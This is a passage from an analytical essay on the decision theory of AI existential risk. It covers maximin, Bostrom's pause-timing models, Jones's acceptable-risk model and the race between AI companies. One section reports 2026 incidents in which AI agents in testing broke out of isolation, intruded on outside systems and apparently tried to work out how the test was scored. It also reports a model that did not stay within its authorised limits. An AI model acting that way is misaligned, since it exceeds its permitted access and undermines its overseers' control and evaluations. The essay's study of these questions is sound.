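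The record of AI forecasting doesn't inspire much confidence either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern in which forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the evidence comes from a limited dataset. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for automating every occupation was 2098, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Superforecasters do not clearly do better. In the 2022 tournament, they gave an AI system only about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

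Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast that gives extinction a 10 percent chance is especially hard to test. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove it wrong, since it gave survival a 90 percent chance, and nobody would be left to check it after extinction.

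Asking more forecasters may not help if they all rely on the same material. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was also 10 percent, with far less spread than among the researchers. The models learn from human writing, including articles about these surveys, so their agreement more likely reflects that shared material than independent evidence for the estimate.

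Harsanyi, by contrast, held that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. A government that allows companies to build transformative AI, but would stop them if it thought the risk was above 5 percent, is acting as if the risk were below 5 percent. If officials have to take a position on the risk anyway, they may as well state it and let others criticise it.

This is a good argument for writing estimates down, but it doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. As with the election bets, the choice shows only which side of the break-even probability the government has acted on, and a government that decided by tossing a coin would also have acted on one side. Harsanyi can tell officials to form a subjective probability, but if one official arrives at 1 percent and another at 40 percent, his theory gives no grounds for rejecting either estimate.

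A better defence is that a decision rarely needs a precise number. One reader of Hanania's article comments that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance justify much the same policy, since either is far too high. Another point from the same discussion is that some optimists may expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous, in which case their low estimates would be no argument against restrictions. This affects how to read nearly every figure above, because a government deciding whether to act needs the probability of disaster both if it acts and if it doesn't, and most surveys measure neither.

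There is also more agreement that the danger is credible than about how large it is. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. Only 7.8 percent called it not at all plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 30.4 percent called it very plausible. The poll's question is roughly the one raised by Gardiner's requirement that a feared outcome be realistic. But researchers can find a danger credible without thinking it likely or making it their chief concern. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio mentions, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry.

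### What the break-ins of 2026 add

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems. The Los Angeles Times describes the July attack as partly what people who fear disaster have long worried about.

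These incidents are the kind of particular fact that Rawls asked for. They show that agents can act outside their permitted limits, in large numbers, without anyone telling them to. Someone whose estimate was low because they thought this would not happen should now raise it. How far to raise it depends on how surprising the break-ins would be in a world where AI turns out to be safe. Suppose you had put the risk of disaster at 10 percent, and you think such break-ins were 90 percent likely by now if AI is heading for disaster and 60 percent likely if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, your new estimate should be

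(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 percent.

If you think the break-ins were only 10 percent likely in a safe world, the result is 50 percent. Nobody has observed many civilisations developing AI and counted how often such break-ins happen, so the 60 and 10 percent figures are as hard to justify as the estimate they are meant to improve.

These incidents are also very far from extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much more capable system might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, was more sceptical. He compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where a single misplaced piece can ruin the whole model. The break-ins are evidence about whether AI systems stay within their limits, but they provide very little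 evidence about whether Larsen or Xing is right.

They might even lower the risk, since a break-in that frightens companies and governments into better safeguards could do more good than harm. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. Neither of the main surveys shows how experts weigh all this, because AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024 and the panel finished a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

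### How much risk would be worth taking

Someone who had a trustworthy estimate of the probability of disaster would still need to know what risk is acceptable. The economist Charles Jones offers a way to work this out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society must choose how many years to continue. Once it stops, it keeps the consumption it has reached and faces no further risk.

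The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. Set today's consumption, c, at 1. Jones assumes that a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the utility of a year of life is

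- 6 + ln c when γ is 1
- 7 − 1/c when γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) when γ is 3

and extinction has a utility of 0. All three formulas give 6 at today's consumption, and all three make a small gain equally valuable at the start. They differ only in what happens as people get richer.

One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent. At the start, this is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything, which costs 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. So society should begin. As consumption rises, life becomes more valuable, so there is more to lose. If γ is above 1, another 10 percent of consumption also becomes worth less. Society should stop when the gain from one more year equals the cost:

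| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Given the same probabilities, a person who maximises expected utility could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction or stop after less than three years, depending on γ. Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, so this range is realistic.

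The annual risk matters just as much. If it were above 1.67 percent, the expected loss from the first year would exceed the gain of 0.1, and society should never start using AI, whatever γ is. The most worried quarter of researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the risk at 25 percent or more. If they meant 25 percent within a decade, the risk is about 2.9 percent a year and society should not use AI. If they meant within a century, it is about 0.29 percent a year, and with γ at 2 society should use AI for some 16 years. The survey question gave no time frame, so the answers could mean either.

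AI might also arrive as a single gamble, with one risk and one lasting gain. The highest acceptable risk is then the break-even probability, 1 − 6/u, where u is the utility of life after the gain:

| γ | Consumption doubles | Consumption grows tenfold | Consumption grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% | Any risk below 100% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth can't justify a 15 percent risk, but when γ is 1 there is no limit, and a large enough gain would justify almost certain extinction. This is a version of Pascal's mugging in which the promised reward is wealth, and it is a good reason to distrust the first row when the gains are very large.

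Jones also considers that AI might help people live longer. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life can be worth as much as the year before. If AI doubled the remaining life of everyone now alive from 40 years to 80, and every year counted equally, the break-even risk would be 50 percent even if nobody became any richer. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can therefore accept far more risk than someone who expects it to make goods cheaper.

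We can also use the table to judge whether the estimates are too unreliable for the decision. The middle half of AI Impacts' researchers gave answers between 1 and 25 percent. If AI offers a tenfold gain and γ is 2, the break-even risk of 13 percent falls inside that range, so we can't tell from the survey whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would use the 25 percent figure and refuse. If γ is 1, the break-even risk is 28 percent and the same person would accept. If AI offered only 1 percent more consumption, the break-even risk would be about 0.17 percent for all three values of γ. Three-quarters of the researchers gave at least 1 percent, so their estimates, if they are roughly right, are good enough to justify refusing the gamble for a gain that small.

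## Transformative AI: whether a safe alternative exists

Harsanyi's passenger can avoid a plane crash by staying in New York, and Rawls's parties can avoid slavery by choosing his two principles. A maximin argument for slowing AI to avoid a catastrophe also needs a safe option. If every option might end in extinction, maximin gives people little reason to slow down. Rawls's conditions also fail if the safe option would leave people with lives they could hardly accept.

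Most of the debate is about four options:

| | Worst outcome | Outcome if all goes well | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | AI kills everyone | Cures and wealth arrive as early as possible | No one new |
| Slow down jointly | The agreement collapses and AI kills everyone | Cures and wealth arrive later, from safer AI | The leading companies and their governments |
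| Stop alone | A rival's AI kills everyone | Rivals follow the example | One company or country |
| Ban | A secret project's AI kills everyone, or enforcement leads to a permanent dictatorship | Life goes on much as it does now | Almost every government |

AI could kill everyone under all four options, so it is hard to use plain maximin to choose between them. The same problem arose with the two jobs once the passenger could also die in New York.

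### Extinction is possible whatever we do

Bostrom made a more general version of this point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, he argued, because a physical catastrophe that began long ago in a distant galaxy could reach the Earth at any moment. Someone who follows maximin should therefore choose whatever would be best if extinction were on its way. Bostrom concluded that we should all start partying, and took this as a reason to reject the rule. Here is an illustration:

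| | Extinction next year | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money on AI safety | 5 | 100 |
| Spend it on a party | 6 | 60 |

The party has the better worst outcome, so maximin favours it however unlikely extinction is. The same reasoning applies to the four AI options. Slowing down means giving something up now for benefits later, so if the world is about to end anyway, continuing at full speed is probably better. A person who adopted maximin because they feared extinction would do nothing to prevent it.

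Leximin also picks the party, because the worst outcomes aren't equal. We could make them equal by giving extinction a utility of 0 no matter how pleasant the last year was. Leximin would then compare 100 with 60 and favour safety. But this doesn't work as well for a ban on AI. Continuing leads to extinction if AI escapes control, while a ban leads to extinction if there is a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped. As with the flight to Chicago, leximin's choice then depends on how we divide the possibilities in the table. It rejects the ban if we list two kinds of pandemic and one kind of AI disaster, and favours it if we do the reverse.

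Gardiner's requirement that feared outcomes be realistic excludes the distant galaxy. It may also exclude exploding stars, since Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, cite an estimate that the chance of an exploding star destroying humanity's future in the next century is one in a billion. But they treat nuclear war and engineered pandemics as uncontroversial threats to our survival, while mentioning AI as a case that people still dispute. A ban on AI would remove neither of the uncontroversial threats. A strict standard of realism might therefore exclude the AI disaster before it excluded the disasters people would face without AI.

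Supporters of slowing down can reply that a ban doesn't cause pandemics, so the only disaster to consider is the one AI could cause, which counts against developing it. This is reasonable if advanced AI would do little to prevent other disasters. If it would do a lot, they have to compare the risk that AI adds with the risk that it removes. Reasoning this way is less like maximin than like Kavka's principle of choosing the option less likely to end in disaster.

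Bostrom replaces maximin with a rule he calls maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes it as a rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, it favours any action that makes extinction less likely, even if some risk remains. It could support slowing AI, but only if that reduces the total risk.

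### The deaths that delay would allow

Even if people could slow AI down safely, they would still need to be satisfied with life in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this life is far from safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

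His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If AI made everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that AI kills everyone immediately, launching it gives an expected

(1 − x) × 1,400 years,

which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even probability would be 33 percent.

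Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that one would have to consider other important factors. He is also more cautious there about the main claim. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the online version he calls it "plausible".

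One problem with the simple model is that it counts only average years of life. If AI were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, so the model would favour launching it. Rawls objected to utilitarianism because it allows trades of this kind. Harsanyi could reply that utility doesn't rise in proportion to years of life, and Bostrom's later models allow for that, but only mildly. Under the standard formula, someone who had the risk aversion he calls typical and valued distant years as much as near ones would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double their remaining years.

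### How long to wait

Never building superintelligence is an extreme option, and many people who want to slow down hope to build it later, when it is safer. Bostrom's next model asks how long they should wait. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if AI is launched now, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, m₀ a person's annual chance of dying today and m₁ their annual chance of dying after a successful launch. His formula implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

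r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how fast waiting reduces the risk. The right side is roughly the chance that a person dies while waiting and so misses a launch that would have gone well. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
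| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. If safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting is usually pointless, although in the model's most extreme case, a 99 percent risk that never falls, it is best never to launch. People who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. But if life after AI is also much better than life now, impatience can justify launching earlier.

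The median risk estimate from AI Impacts' researchers is 10 percent. If safety work reduces that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by about one percentage point. This is less than the right side of the formula, which is about 2.2 points, so people should launch immediately.

However, an annual death rate of 2.5 percent is far too high for a short delay. In a world of 8.3 billion people, it would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Bostrom's figure gives people the right average lifespan but has too many of them dying in the first few years. With the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent, the right side of the formula falls to about 0.6 points, and people should wait nearly five years, until the risk is down to 6 percent. The wait is slightly shorter if we allow for today's population getting older. So Bostrom's method can support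 a substantial delay at the level of risk that the median researcher reports, provided that the delay makes AI safer.

Bostrom's model also counts only people alive today. He deliberately left the interests of future generations for later work. If they are included, as in the earlier example with ten quadrillion future people, even a one-in-100-million risk of extinction outweighs the deaths of the roughly 62 million people who could die during a year's delay. He showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future people this way. Opponents of delay can reply that these people may never exist, and that patients who are dying now have a stronger claim.

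The mathematician Olle Häggström responded more sharply in *Full Speed Ahead*, which describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. At 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His fear is a reminder that the people whose lives Bostrom hopes to extend would also bear the risk and may not want to take it, though it doesn't answer Bostrom's calculation.

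### Satisfactory for whom?

The risk worth accepting can differ from person to person. If AI would add 20 years to anyone's life, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 25 percent, because 75 percent of 80 years is 60. Someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable.

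Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a problem for anyone who uses Rawls to argue for slowing down, because if the worst-off are the people who are dying, the difference principle may require a gamble on faster cures. Rawls could answer that his principle compares people by income rather than health, but that answer gave him trouble with Harsanyi's two patients. Another reply is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so society should give priority to the young, who have more to lose. Bostrom admits that this view would favour considerably longer delays. He rejects it on the grounds that when people want to stop living at seventy, the main reasons are illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

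Whether slowing secures a satisfactory level also depends on which version of Rawls's condition we use. In 1971 he required that the chooser care little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum. Almost everyone cares about getting a cure for cancer, so slowing down fails this test. In 2001 he required only that the guaranteed minimum be satisfactory. Most people in rich countries would probably call their lives satisfactory, and a few years of delay would leave those lives much as they are. A terminally ill patient would disagree, and so might someone in extreme poverty. A permanent ban is harder to defend than a delay, because everyone alive today would have to give up hope of the benefits of transformative AI.

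### A pause near the end

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers know how to build superintelligence but before they put it into general use. Safety researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He gives an example in which the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, he recommends a pause of 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 10 percent, and waiting longer would do more harm than good.

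In some of his scenarios, people should even speed up development so that this productive period comes sooner. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but warns in *Import AI 445* (2026) that it is risky.

Supporters of an earlier slowdown have good reason to doubt that a late pause would happen. Developers would have to recognise the right moment and stop just when the rewards for continuing were greatest. If a dangerous system escaped during testing, the pause would come too late. Opponents can say that an early pause wastes effort on systems that differ from the dangerous ones, and that people may be less willing to pause again if the first one seems pointless.

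In this example, even Bostrom's late pause leaves a risk of about 10 percent. A person who maximises expected years of life may accept that risk, but someone who follows maximin would not, nor would many people who reject maximin.

### Who can choose to slow down?

Bostrom models the launch date as if one person could set it. He is clear that nobody can, and this matters even more for maximin, which ranks only the options a chooser has.

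Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one would run a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and the careless one 15 percent, so the overall risk is 10 percent. If the careful company stops alone, the risk rises to 15 percent. If its example persuades the other to do another year of safety work, and that work halves the rival's risk, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent. Stopping alone therefore reduces the risk only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the rival. With more companies in the race, the odds of persuading all of them are probably worse.

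Developers may also want to take more risk than is good for everyone else. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Unlike humanity as a whole, the head of an AI company cannot wait for centuries. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because they could make a launch attractive to someone who would otherwise have waited.

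Events in 2026 show the limits of what companies will do alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A careful company in the example above could defend this policy, but if every company adopted it, none of them would have a reason to stop in a close race.

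OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training again. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that it also gave up a planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A leading company can therefore pause without waiting for an agreement. But OpenAI was responding to problems with its own systems, and its pauses did not limit its rivals.

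Joint action has made less progress. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A company can bring in evaluators on its own, but the other two steps require rivals or governments to agree. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

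As of October 2026, companies and governments can try to bring about a joint slowdown, but none of them can choose one alone. A government can choose to seek an agreement, which may fail. The worst outcome of seeking an agreement is the same as that of continuing, although seeking one may make that outcome less likely.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom considers three ways of slowing down. The leading developer could use its lead for extra safety work. This requires no new authority, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but the leaders are currently only months apart. A single government could impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might drive the work abroad or into the military. An international ban could prevent both, but only with strict enforcement that might become oppressive.

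He lists many other dangers. Computer chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, leading to explosive progress when the pause ends. A temporary pause could become permanent. A recession could make countries more hostile to each other. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, people may ignore later warnings.

These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but supporters can reply that a race without a pause also encourages secrecy, military projects and hostility between countries. A list of possible harms doesn't show how much better or worse a pause would make these problems. Bostrom accepts that calls for a pause may do good even if they fail, for example by increasing funding for safety work. He also describes a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their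 biggest AI centres were idle. This would have fewer of the dangers of a worldwide ban, but it would also achieve less.

### How Rawls's parties would see extinction

Extinction seems an obvious example of an outcome people could hardly accept. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls never discussed it, and argue that his parties would be greatly concerned about it. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. Nobody would want their ancestors to have ignored a threat to everyone's existence. Rawls also accepts that people's basic needs come before even the basic liberties, because liberties are worthless to someone who can't use them. That reason applies to survival too, since the dead can't use any liberties.

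Porter and Gibbons define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys people's ability to develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life. This includes extinction and irreversible worldwide tyranny. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of such a catastrophe over the next century is about 1 in 6, and argue that even a tenth of that risk would worry the parties.

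Their argument supports a general duty to reduce these risks. It is less useful for AI, because Rawls allows the parties to use only facts that are well established and uncontroversial. The parties could agree that each generation must protect the next from extinction even if they did not know whether AI poses such a threat. Legislators, who know much more about their own time, would have to decide whether slowing AI is part of that duty.

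Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy may not be the best system for preventing catastrophes, because voters are often ignorant and irrational and elected politicians neglect the distant future. They conclude that the parties have some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to let societies experiment with systems that protect the other liberties without giving everyone an equal vote.

This is uncomfortable for Rawls, whose argument from the worst case was meant to protect the basic liberties, including the equal vote. It is also uncomfortable for both sides of the AI debate. People who want a ban have to explain how to enforce it without giving a government dangerous powers, while those who want to continue developing AI have to explain why a few companies may take a risk on behalf of everyone else, who never voted on it.

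Forethought's *Against Maxipok* shows how preventing extinction can lower the expected value of the future. In its example, a new world government could reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If a future without the world government is worth 100, keeping the status quo has an expected value of 99 and creating the world government has a value of 95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice if its rule counts as an "OK outcome". The numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to a ban on AI that requires permanent surveillance.

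### Futures worse than extinction

A permanent tyranny could be so cruel that extinction would be better. If so, extinction is not the worst outcome, and strong aversion to risk can favour it. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* describes three possible futures: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, and a trillion miserable lives. If survival could lead to either of the last two, maximin favours certain extinction, however unlikely the misery is.

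The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that a much milder rule can have a similar result. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, discusses longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future should be among our highest priorities. He measures utility in years of extremely happy life and imagines four futures. The table shows what each contributes to the value of the status quo under expected utility, and under Buchak's rule with r(q) = q²:

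| | Utility | Probability | Expected utility | Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 trillion | 1 billion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 99 billion | 98 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | About 200 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −2 trillion |

The total is about 99 trillion under expected utility, so preventing extinction is extremely valuable. Under Buchak's rule it is about minus 1.9 trillion, which is worse than extinction. Squaring the 1 in 100,000 chance of the best future reduces its weight to 1 in 10 billion, while the weight on the worst future doubles. Pettigrew gets the same ranking with less caution. At an exponent of 1.5, a person values a 50% chance of seeing 100 birds on a trip about as much as being certain to see 35, which is cautious but hardly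 strange.

Pettigrew argues that even people who are not cautious may have to choose this way. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers reaches a dangerous stretch and can't consult the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further. *Respect for Others' Risk Attitudes and the Long-Run Future* notes that she applies a cautious default especially to choices that affect future people. Pettigrew finds her version too strong, since a government can permissibly build nuclear power stations even though its most cautious citizens object.

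He does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. Many readers will instead decide that something must be wrong with adding up happiness across billions of years, and he remains agnostic.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person has better options than trying to end humanity, such as working directly against permanent tyranny, war and other causes of misery. For any given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to make a good future more likely than to make extinction more likely. Trying to end humanity could also backfire. Few people would agree to it, so it would probably involve war or other violence, and a failed attempt could cause the misery it was meant to prevent.

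They also doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk, especially those of future people, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. They think a more natural explanation for the intuition that the climbing leader should turn back is that the others haven't agreed to a serious risk of injury, though they don't claim there really is a duty to avoid such risks. They allow that elected representatives, who are among the people deciding about AI, may be an exception.

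Either continuing AI development at full speed or banning it worldwide could lead to a future worse than extinction. Continuing might give a dictator AI systems that make revolt impossible, and a ban might create the powers a dictator needs. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome has to decide which tyranny would be crueller, even if one is far more likely.

### If one of the conditions fails

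If the probabilities prove reliable enough, governments don't need maximin and can compare the risk with a break-even probability, as in Jones's model. A well-supported estimate of 10 percent would rule out AI that brought only modest gains, while one of one in a million would make a long delay hard to justify. Supporters and opponents of delay should therefore both want better safety tests. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where superintelligence is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent.

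If slowing down doesn't secure a satisfactory level, opponents can argue that refusing to build AI is itself a dangerous gamble with the lives of the sick and the old. Supporters can try to make waiting more bearable by seeking a breakthrough against ageing that doesn't require superintelligence, which in Bostrom's model would make much longer delays worthwhile. If the problem is instead that rivals would continue, supporters have to work on inspections and agreements first. Until those efforts succeed, one company's decision to stop has to rest on its likely effect on the others.

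If the worst outcomes of continuing are bad but tolerable, governments could treat AI more like other risky technologies, letting companies proceed, making them pay for the damage and tightening the rules after accidents. Supporters of slowing would object that nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, so this policy is safe only if smaller accidents come first. If a ban could itself lead to something intolerable, its supporters have good reason to prefer a slowdown with a fixed end date, inspectors who answer to more than one country, and a new vote before any extension.
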